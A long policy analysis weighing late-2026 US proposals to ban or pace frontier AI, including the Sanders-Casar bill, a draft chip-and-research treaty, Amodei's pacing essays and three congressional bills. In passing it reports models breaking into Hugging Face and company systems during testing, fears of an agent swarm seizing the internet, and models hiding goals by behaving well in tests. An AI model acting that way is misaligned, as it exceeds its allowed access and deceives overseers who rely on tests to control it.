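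Schlangen's other objection, that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, is weaker. Governments forbid people to keep nuclear material or homemade explosives before any harm occurs, and nobody could prosecute a developer after human extinction. But AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, whereas someone who enriches uranium knows what he is making. The bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that you know about, and staff at every leading laboratory know that their next model may speed up AI research, so they could be at risk of prosecution from the day the bill took effect.

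A third problem is that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. The missing definition has mattered more since November, when Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X and then proposed a "skinny bill" on that subject alone. He called it "a really important priority" for the new Congress and thought it might win some Republican support. He described it as lasting until people had better control of the situation, which would make it a pause rather than a permanent ban. When an interviewer asked how it would work, Casar referred back to the larger bill.

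A narrow bill would only stop developers from using their own models to build the next ones. It would be far easier to defend than the precursor list because it would leave ordinary users' tools alone, but it would be hard to write. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, some of which presumably helps to train Claude's successors. Congress would have to decide whether the ban covers writing that code, or only systems that also choose experiments and run them without a person in charge. A strict definition would take away a tool that most programmers at these companies use every day, while a loose one would allow nearly everything that worries Casar.

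In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) found "a lot to like" but thought a "permanent, unilateral ban" by the United States went too far. When he wrote the post, the sponsors had published only their summary. He had told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he thought a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for several years, until people understood regulation and alignment much better. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but also declined to endorse the ban, asking for "a more measured approach".

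The sponsors partly address the objection that the United States would be acting alone. Their bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and Sanders has urged President Trump to negotiate limits with China's president, Xi Jinping. But the domestic rules would not depend on those talks. Casar said that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement, but that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't address foreign developers.

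Marcus is more convincing about permanence. The argument from extinction supports a ban only while nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely. A later Congress could repeal a permanent ban, but supporters of a safe system would have to win a vote in both chambers against whatever coalition had grown used to the ban. Supporters of the ban might prefer it that way, because companies would lobby constantly over whether they had met any condition for lifting it. Even so, tens of thousands of people signed a public statement in late 2025 asking for a prohibition only until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely, along with strong public support.

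Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that British lawmakers have a parallel bill to ban superintelligent AI. Even if both countries passed their bills, each would still need a way to check on developers elsewhere.

### A draft treaty on chips and research

Scher and colleagues wrote their agreement, which MIRI published in November 2025, to provide that check. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A deal between the United States and China might gain a couple of years if nobody enforced it in other countries. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition of nearly every state, offering members security and access to AI infrastructure and using sanctions to press others to join.

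The agreement would ban training any model with more than 10^24 total operations, a tenth of the limit in the Sanders and Casar bill. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they chose low limits because setting them too high could be catastrophic. Companies would lose the right to train anything on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, and smaller laboratories would need official permission for much of their work.

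To enforce the limits, governments would first have to find the chips. They would combine mandatory reporting with sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and tips from whistleblowers, and track new chips as they left the factory. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips but lose the right to decide where to put them and the right to use them in private. This would affect many universities and ordinary businesses as well as frontier AI companies.

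By a rough calculation, a secret cluster of the largest permitted size, 16 chips, could evade the monitoring rule fairly easily but would need years for a forbidden run. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in a number format commonly used for training, and real runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 16 chips would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. Over five years, whoever attempted the forbidden run would have a good chance of getting caught, or of finishing with an obsolete model.

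Better methods let developers build an equally capable model with less computation, so the agreement would also restrict research. The law would prohibit some machine learning research and research that could help people evade monitoring, and inspectors would interview researchers to check compliance. Scientists would no longer be free to study certain questions and publish the answers, and in the United States this would immediately be challenged on free-speech grounds. Scher and colleagues describe these limits as narrow but say they may expand. The limits could hurt an individual researcher more than any limit on chips, since they might end a career.

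The United States and China would each verify compliance for themselves, because neither would trust the other's word. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might show whether someone was training a new model or running an existing one, so inspectors could visit less often. Governments would give up some secrecy, and military data centres would be the hardest sites to open to inspection. If a country built superintelligence anyway, the coalition would disrupt the project, possibly with military force in extreme cases.

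The agreement is a pause with no fixed end date. It would last until people could develop superintelligence safely, which could take decades. An executive council would govern it, with only the United States and China as members at first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and offer a version that countries could adopt in stages.

### Why restraint may become more expensive

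Peter Barnett (not the Matthew Barnett who argued against alliances with artists) helped draft the agreement. In *The Closing Window* (2026), he asks whether governments could still impose such a regime later if they decided they needed it. He identifies 15 developments that would make restraint harder and judges how easily people could undo each one.

| How hard to undo | Developments |
|---|---|
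| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running for longer; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of models that can operate and copy themselves without human help |
| Difficult | Chips spreading too widely to track; chip production spreading to more factories; training across many small sites; the failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change, such as war between the United States and China |
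| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors; the political influence of AI companies; states refusing inspections; a lack of credible enforcement |

More efficient training would gradually make any fixed limit on computation ineffective. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years at the slower rate, or in just over one year at the faster rate. A small unmonitored cluster could then train it in weeks. Barnett therefore thinks a halt lasting more than a few months would need at least some limits on research.

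One proposal would limit training before inference because training is much easier to detect. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which sit in large buildings and use a great deal of electricity, while the finished model can run on a few chips. A government can therefore prevent training by watching a small number of companies. If it waits until the model exists, it may have to watch everyone with a decent server.

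Deleting the model afterwards wouldn't solve the problem. During training, developers make many copies across many chips and save earlier versions. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A company could destroy every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival government, and it might be tempted to hide one. The Sanders and Casar bill faces the same difficulty, because its new department could supervise the destruction of a superintelligence without ever knowing whether any copies remained.

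If somebody released such a model, thousands of people might download it. If the model could also operate by itself, acquiring computers and copying itself onto them, governments might consider desperate measures. Peter Barnett cites a RAND report that examined electromagnetic pulses and an attempt to shut down the global internet, and he doubts that even these would be certain to work. A limit on training seems much less drastic than either measure.

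Society's growing dependence on AI is a political obstacle to a halt rather than a technical one. As businesses, armies and private users come to rely on AI, they would lose more from a halt, and those losses are easier to see than the danger it would prevent. Some people will have AI companions they don't want to lose, and others will be waiting for medical advances, including ones that companies have promised but not delivered. Investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. Peter Barnett acknowledges that job losses and misuse could push public opinion towards a halt.

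His proposed regime would therefore let people keep using existing models. A hospital or software firm would keep the tools it had and lose only later improvements, and chip owners could still earn money by running permitted models. This would greatly reduce the cost of stopping, though it wouldn't protect investors who had paid for growth. The regime depends on monitoring that can reliably distinguish training from inference. If governments couldn't trust the monitoring, they might have to switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it, and users would lose the existing models too.

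The compromise works only while existing models are safe enough to keep, and this may be the weakest point in the plan. Peter Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either. He assumes that current models meet none of these tests. But METR's estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research at Anthropic, so some current models may meet the second test or come close. In that case, governments would also have to monitor inference, at least inside the leading companies, and a pause would already be more burdensome than his plan implies. Supporters could take this as a reason to hurry.

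He doesn't claim to know when it will be too late. Nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it, so he advises governments to act early rather than wait for a clear signal. This is sensible if acting early does little harm. But uncertainty about the deadline is a better reason to prepare for a halt than to start one now, because the same reasoning would have supported a halt in 2023, when Amodei thinks developers would have learned little from one.

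Peter Barnett recommends that governments prepare by locating existing chips, enforcing export controls and requiring new chips to confirm their location in order to function. Companies would have to report their models' capabilities, their incidents and their stocks of hardware, and governments would fund research into better monitoring. He describes the costs as relatively small, and they are small compared with those of a halt. But the measures would still restrict people who have little to do with frontier AI. For example, he suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steering these buyers towards renting computing power from large providers. A start-up that can now buy its own chips would instead depend on a cloud company, which might well be a competitor.

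## The case for regulated pacing

Supporters of regulated pacing would let companies keep developing frontier models but give a public authority the power to slow or block particular ones. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as "moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed", in one country or worldwide. A developer would keep the right to train its next model but would no longer decide alone when to build, use or sell it.

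### Amodei's three essays

Dario Amodei is the best-known advocate of this position, and his own company, Anthropic, would be among the first affected. For several years Anthropic had mostly pressed for preparatory measures, such as export controls on chips, data collection on AI's effects on jobs, and laws requiring developers to publish their safety tests and report serious incidents. Amodei feared that stricter rules written too early would miss the real dangers, because nobody yet knew exactly what form those dangers would take. Anthropic had met this problem in its own voluntary policies, where following a fixed list of requirements could easily mean spending 95% of the compliance effort on things that mattered very little.

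*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay, argued that the time had come for binding rules because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had shown that frontier AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He expected biological risks to follow. He proposed regulating AI roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside experts would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, but only on those grounds and with safeguards against political favouritism.

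One weakness of the comparison with aircraft is that an AI model can do harm before it is released, while an uncertified plane in its hangar cannot. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them, and a power to block releases would not have prevented that.

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors do, and would examine training as well as finished models. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Then democratic governments would seek a deal with authoritarian ones. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in the OpenAI incident could take over the whole internet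 as a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Under his plan, as LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* summarises it, the United States would pressure China by tightening chip export controls and cracking down on distillation. It would also propose a treaty that bans uses of AI such as designing biological weapons and limits the speed of recursive self-improvement.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wanted a legal speed limit on self-improvement. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

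Such a wait would slow development by a larger percentage as AI self-improvement sped up, which is what Amodei wants. As a rough illustration, suppose a developer needs 120 days to build each generation of models and can't start on the next until the wait ends. A 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to 210 days and cut the pace by 43%, while Anthropic's 14 days would cut it by about 10%. If AI later shortened the building time to 30 days, the 90-day wait would cut the pace by 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because engineers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

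### Faster drugs and wage insurance

Amodei would slow the development of AI but speed up many of its uses. A drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European regulation, and he expects AI to overwhelm that system with new candidates. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI predictions in place of some experiments, such as toxicity tests on several animal species. Patients might then get new drugs sooner even if the models that discovered them arrived later. Opponents can fairly reply that governments could reform drug approval without slowing AI, and patients would then benefit from both faster approval and earlier discoveries.

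The June essay also proposes economic help for people harmed by AI, but not for those a slowdown would harm. Under wage insurance, someone who lost an $80,000 job and took one at $60,000 would receive the difference. Employers would get tax incentives to keep staff. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, governments could pay a basic income out of taxes on AI companies or capital gains, or give everyone some investments through universal capital accounts. Amodei accepts that some of these measures would make markets less efficient, but expects AI's productivity gains to make up for the loss.

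An electrician who lost work because a company cancelled a data centre might qualify for wage insurance, depending on how Congress wrote it. An investor or a patient waiting for a cure would get nothing. The scheme also relies on rapid growth for its tax revenue, so a long slowdown would leave less money to pay out, though presumably fewer people would need it.

### Would the rules protect Anthropic?

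When a leading company helps write the rules for its industry, people reasonably suspect regulatory capture, meaning that the rules will serve the company. Karpf agrees with Amodei that an unregulated race for market share is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Anthropic has told investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and Karpf doesn't think the AI industry should regulate itself.

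One worry is that small firms couldn't afford the tests and audits. Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly asks legislators to address this by sparing young companies that are not at the frontier. Legislators took up the idea in the Great American AI Act, a House draft from June. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft applied its duties for large frontier developers only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This threshold protects start-ups, but not a firm that has just grown large enough to challenge the leaders.

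A leading company could also use its influence to keep the rules weak, and critics have better evidence for this concern. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The list omitted automated research, the fourth danger in Amodei's June essay. Developers could have paid their own evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. The bill would also have displaced some state laws.

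Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would arguably make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* suggests one reason: the Commerce Department would in effect become the only agency able to stop a model. Anthropic replied that the draft contained policies it had openly advocated since June.

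Amodei also cites Anthropic's own conduct, writing that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that its good practices spread when rivals have to compete for the same staff. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Investors don't seem to have considered the latest sacrifice, a 14-day wait, very large. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but two weeks is short compared with the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants from everyone.

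In November, Amodei warned that people should not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). His outline from that month was stricter than the leaked draft because it would limit self-improvement. A bill with such a limit exists, so a fair test of the capture charge is whether Anthropic now lobbies for it.

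### Three bills in December 2026

The prospects for legislation should improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, though Stanton expects that the White House may be unreceptive. Lawmakers have put forward three proposals. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act revises a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with her support. Senator Adam Schiff wrote the MONITOR Act. Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

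All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table draws on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Evidence that a model is dangerous | Any planned release of an advanced model | Planned release, or planned use inside the company |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
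| Who decides | The federal government, with no binding safety standards to apply | The federal government, which must approve each release | The Commerce Secretary, under federal safety standards |
| What a developer loses | The right to release a model that the government blocks | The right to release any advanced model without permission | The right to use or release a model that fails; control over its own pace; some protection from lawsuits |
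| State law | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |

FRONTIER and MONITOR differ most in what happens when the government does nothing. Under FRONTIER a release would go ahead unless officials stopped it, while under MONITOR it would wait until they approved it. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law, so the change might be smaller than it looks. But a short-staffed agency would delay every developer under MONITOR and hardly any under FRONTIER.

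Staffing could well be a problem. The obvious candidate for much of the work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body already in the Commerce Department. In June, the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) put CAISI's budget at $15 million a year, which the Great American AI Act would have raised to $100 million. Even $100 million is only 2% of what OpenAI spent on research and development computing in 2024.

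None of the bills could do much until Commerce had set up its regulator. Hashim and colleagues give a timetable only for SAFE. Its emergency powers would begin almost at once, and most of its other rules would take effect after 18 months. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the emergency power as "targeted" at models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and promises civil penalties for violations.

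The treatment of state law in federal AI proposals has changed quickly. The June draft would have written the leading safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and displaced state rules for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but judged it worse than nothing because it pre-empted state law so broadly. The July version of FRONTIER set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As late as September, a Senate draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models also overrode state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

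By December all three sponsors had dropped the idea of overriding stronger state laws, and Jacobs was calling her bill "a floor – not a ceiling". Developers would therefore come under federal control without getting a single set of national rules in return, so they have less reason to support any of these bills.

### How SAFE would limit the growth of capabilities

SAFE would let CAISI require a developer to "specify ... and adhere to" bounds on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. The wording suggests that the developer would propose a limit and CAISI would enforce it, though CAISI could presumably reject a limit that was too loose. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues read these powers as enough to ban fully automated AI research.

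Suppose a developer's best model can finish software tasks that take a skilled person 20 hours, and the developer's limit allows that figure to double every six months. A new model that reached 40 hours after three months would break the limit, but it would already be on the company's servers by the time anyone measured it. CAISI could forbid staff to use the model, but would have to trust the evaluators inside the company to notice violations. The company would also have a reason to test its models badly, since a poor score would keep it under the limit.

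A limit on inputs avoids some of this, because officials can count chips and computing before training starts. But it shares a weakness that Peter Barnett identified in any fixed limit on computation, which is that a developer with more efficient methods could still improve quickly without using more computing. CAISI would probably need to limit both, and to count experiments as well as final training runs.

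Growth limits could also keep companies in their current order. If two companies may each double their models' abilities every six months, and one starts six months behind, it will stay six months behind as long as both obey. This is a more precise version of Karpf's complaint about pacing. CAISI could address it by letting the slower company grow faster until it caught up, but there would then be more companies at the frontier.

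The 18-month delay may matter more than any of these problems. If Congress passed SAFE on January 1, 2027, its growth limits would start in July 2028, about ten months after the end of the period when Amodei feared a swarm could take over the internet. Until the limits started, the government would have only its emergency powers.

### The White House accord

The industry has made voluntary promises under the September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei notes that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

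These dates fall long before any of the three bills could take effect, and the auditors may gain experience that FRONTIER and MONITOR would later rely on. But the accord is voluntary and takes away no legal rights. A company that missed a deadline would embarrass itself and might anger the president, though it could still train and release any model the law allowed. The accord doesn't change state laws or bind developers that made no commitments, and none of its deadlines limits how fast anyone may build AI.

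### Terms that might make a slowdown acceptable

Legislators can write a restriction so that fewer people lose from it, or so that those who do get something in return. Thresholds are the most common device. The June draft used revenue, and the July version of FRONTIER scaled its duties to the developer's size. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have required testing above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Revenue is easy to check, but a well-funded laboratory with nothing yet on sale would escape a revenue threshold. A compute threshold would cover that laboratory, though more efficient training would gradually make the threshold obsolete.

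If a law has an expiry date, legislators must vote again to keep it, and the losing side knows its loss need not be permanent. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the one clear example in these drafts, but that expiry date applies to the displacement of state law, so it would have protected states rather than developers. Neither the SAFE sponsors' announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison mentions an expiry date for the restrictions themselves. Safety advocates may not mind, since companies could accumulate chips and research while waiting for the restrictions to expire.

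Conditions for lifting a restriction tie its end to evidence instead of a date. A licence includes such a condition, because a model that passes may be sold. Deciding what should loosen a limit on growth is harder. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill offers a partial model. Under the text on Congress.wiki, officials would use test results to recommend standards and licensing rules that match the risks they found, which could make the rules stricter as easily as looser. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act sets conditions for ending its pause, but they concern the new department's staff and rules.

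Published summaries of the three December bills mention no compensation for developers, investors or workers who would lose from a slowdown, and they don't include Amodei's wage insurance. SAFE's liability rule would instead make developers pay people harmed by their models.

Exempting existing models, as Peter Barnett's regime would, most directly protects the public from losing products they already use. MONITOR's approval rule would presumably not affect models already on sale, since it applies before release. SAFE's emergency power to stop dangerous models might apply to them, and Amodei's June plan would let the government reverse a release. Users could then have little warning before losing a product they depended on. A blanket exemption would prevent that, but it would also stop the government from withdrawing a model whose dangers were discovered only after people had started using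 it.

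## The case against paying for a slowdown

Exemptions and expiry dates would not satisfy someone who thinks slowing AI is a mistake. The most familiar objections are lost growth and delayed cures. Opponents also argue that a pause might never end, that it would give China the lead, and that places that resisted new technology in the past usually suffered for it. These arguments would still have some force even if a year of delay did little harm.

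### Doubting the danger, or fearing the remedy

Opponents of a slowdown disagree with one another about whether AI is dangerous. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, wrote that many of the most dire risks "remain speculative", while the benefits are already tangible (ITIF, 2026). In the same statement, published on 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, he called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". He wants safety research and testing to continue alongside the development of more capable models.

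Castro objects that the bill relies on "predictions about what AI might become", but much of his own case does too. The medical breakthroughs and lower household costs he expects from more capable systems haven't happened yet, so if the risks should be discounted as speculative, some of the benefits should be too.

Other opponents accept that advanced AI is dangerous but think restricting it would increase the danger. They fear that careful developers would stop while careless ones carried on, or that a pause would create an overhang and end in a sudden leap in capabilities. Some are more afraid of the government that would have to enforce the restriction. Another alarming incident might change Castro's mind, but these opponents would need to see a restriction that works.

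Matthew Barnett took a middle position when he wrote about long pauses in 2023. He agreed that a global AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state, at least if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he didn't think anyone had shown that it was. The arguments seemed abstract to him, and GPT-4 appeared to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. Since then, models have broken into real companies' systems during tests. This is firmer evidence than he had, though so far it mostly shows models pursuing their assigned tasks recklessly rather than the hidden intentions that worry people most.

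### Would a pause ever end?

Barnett worried about a legal restriction that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end. He put the chance of such a restriction at between 10% and 50%. Governments might impose it deliberately, or adopt a short pause and keep extending it. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a complete phase-out. Regulators could also tighten ordinary rules until development was no longer worthwhile, without anyone voting for a ban.

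The main difficulty is deciding when to end the pause. If the law requires companies to prove that a new model is safe, they may never manage it, because a capable model could behave well in tests to conceal its goals. Barnett doubted that companies could meet such a standard in decades, let alone six months. Meanwhile, chips and methods would keep improving, so the longer the pause lasted, the larger the jump in capability would be when it ended. That would give a cautious government more reason to extend it. People who oppose AI for other reasons, such as fear for their jobs, would support the extension.

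This objection matters little to Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty already allows for a halt lasting decades. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would be much easier to end because it depends only on staffing and rules. The objection should most worry people who want a brief pause and would regret a long one.

Some of Barnett's precedents were temporary, while others have lasted. Scientists soon ended their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The United States also lifted a 2014 moratorium on funding research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. But a 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests led to a 1963 treaty that still bans them above ground. Bans on human cloning and on germline editing, which changes genes that children inherit, show no sign of ending.

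One likely reason for the difference is demand. Few people stood to gain much from cloning a human being, so hardly anyone lobbied to make it legal, but biologists badly wanted to resume their work with DNA. If so, a pause on AI would face enormous pressure to end, from investors and users as well as developers. Germany's phase-out doesn't fit this explanation, because it closed a valuable industry over the objections of the companies that owned it. A handful of cases is too few to establish how likely an indefinite pause is, and the wide range of 10% to 50% largely reflects that.

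### How much policing would it take?

Barnett also argued that a long pause would need intrusive policing worldwide. He compared countries that might break a pause to tax havens. Governments generally want to stop tax havens, but they survive because any one country can attract money by offering a low tax rate. A country that broke a pause on AI might gain far more than a tax haven does.

Enforcement would also get harder with time. Barnett noted that the price of computation had halved every two or three years since 1945. He also cited an estimate from image recognition that the computation needed for a given result halved about every nine months. The rates Peter Barnett cites are all faster. If both trends continued for a decade, with hardware prices halving every two and a half years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $6,000. At that price, governments would have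 to watch ordinary computers and stop researchers from sharing better methods.

Matthew Barnett concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he called this uncertain. He also feared the damage would outlast the pause. East Germans, for example, still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification.

The best reply is that ordinary regulation has stifled whole fields before without turning any country into a police state. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply more than half of American electricity by 2000. Nuclear power has supplied about a fifth since the late 1980s, partly because safety rules kept making new plants more expensive. The rest of the economy kept growing. Germline editing is an even better example, because the restraint has held across rival countries. After a researcher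 in China edited the genes of human embryos that were carried to birth, the Chinese authorities arrested him.

Regulation of this kind works mostly by discouraging investors and ambitious researchers, who leave a field when they can't expect to profit from it. A long pause would therefore probably slow the two trends that Barnett extrapolated. AI also depends on advanced chips, and only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work at several stages of making them. Governments could regulate those companies without monitoring everyone who owns a computer.

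This reply is convincing for a pause of several years but weaker for one of several decades, because AI differs from nuclear power in ways that matter more as time passes. An AI model, unlike a reactor, can be copied onto a portable drive. AI may also become the source of most economic growth, in which case banning it would be more like banning electricity in 1880 than closing one industry. Its military value also gives states a reason to evade a ban, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the treaty against biological weapons and went on developing them in secret.

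Matthew Barnett's two claims are in some tension. If only a police state could sustain a pause, a pause without one would eventually collapse rather than last for ever. He could answer that ordinary rules might hold for a few decades, long enough to deprive most people now alive of whatever benefits AI would have brought them. That worry is coherent, but much less frightening than global tyranny.

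### Losing the lead to China

President Trump's objection to a slowdown is that the United States is ahead and should stay there. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that on 13 September, a day after Amodei called for slower progress, Trump suggested that winning the race would help with the risks. He accepted that there could be guardrails but described none. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some safety measures" but said that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security.

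*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies regard the industry's safety concerns as overblown or self-serving. The administration has been fairly consistent about this. In early September, two of its officials hosted the meeting that produced the G20 Carolina Principles, which, according to Forkast, advise governments against creating new regulators for AI. The White House accord later that month set no limit on the speed of AI development.

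Castro made the same argument about the Sanders and Casar bill, writing that "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does". He thought a ban would give Beijing a strategic advantage and do "nothing to eliminate the underlying risks".

How soon China would benefit depends on the size of the American lead. Epoch AI finds that American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

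The gap may have narrowed since. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, the German broadcaster DW (2026) described China as lagging by "just a few months". Epoch AI (2026) finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months since January. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, but that figure compares open models with closed ones, not countries. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking, one of the abilities that most worry governments. Seven or eight months is still the best general estimate, although CAISI's test predates Kimi K3.

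A lead of that size would last for years under a mild slowdown but less than a year under a complete halt. Suppose the lead is eight months and Chinese developers keep moving at the current American pace. If American companies stopped completely, China would catch up in eight months. If they cut their pace by 43%, as a 90-day wait between models might, it would take about 19 months. A 10% cut, roughly what Anthropic's own 14-day wait might cause, would preserve some of the lead for more than six years. Castro's argument is therefore very strong against a permanent American ban but fairly weak against modest pacing.

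China would probably catch up more slowly than the calculation suggests. Chinese companies have limited access to the best chips, and American firms accuse some of them of copying from American models. If the accusations are right, slower progress in the United States would also leave Chinese developers with less to copy. On the other hand, if AI starts to speed up its own development, an eight-month lead would mean a much bigger difference in ability than it does now, and giving it up would be a bigger loss.

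People who accept the danger also object that the most careful companies tend to comply first. Anthropic has adopted a waiting period that its competitors have not, and if it loses the lead by waiting, a less careful company will build the most powerful model. This prediction is based on incentives, and there is little direct evidence for it yet. The objection applies mainly to voluntary restraint. A law with real inspections would bind all American companies, careful or not, but the problem would remain between countries because the law would not bind foreign companies.

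Supporters of a ban can answer that if nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds one first wins nothing, and racing only brings the disaster closer. They can accept every figure about the American lead over China and still want to stop. Trump's slogan depends on the winner being able to control what it has built. Castro is also wrong to say that a ban would do nothing about the risks, since a halt by the only country at the frontier would at least postpone them by several months.

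### What China has agreed to

If China stopped at the same time and each side could check on the other, as in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, neither would fall behind the other. That would remove most of the rivalry argument, provided that other countries couldn't catch up in the meantime.

China is willing to talk. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to a new round of talks on AI safety. In September Xi Jinping visited Washington, where he urged that AI stay "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *Urgent* (2026) that the visit produced agreements to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up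 a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the talks to cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the talks had not yet begun, and public statements had not explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

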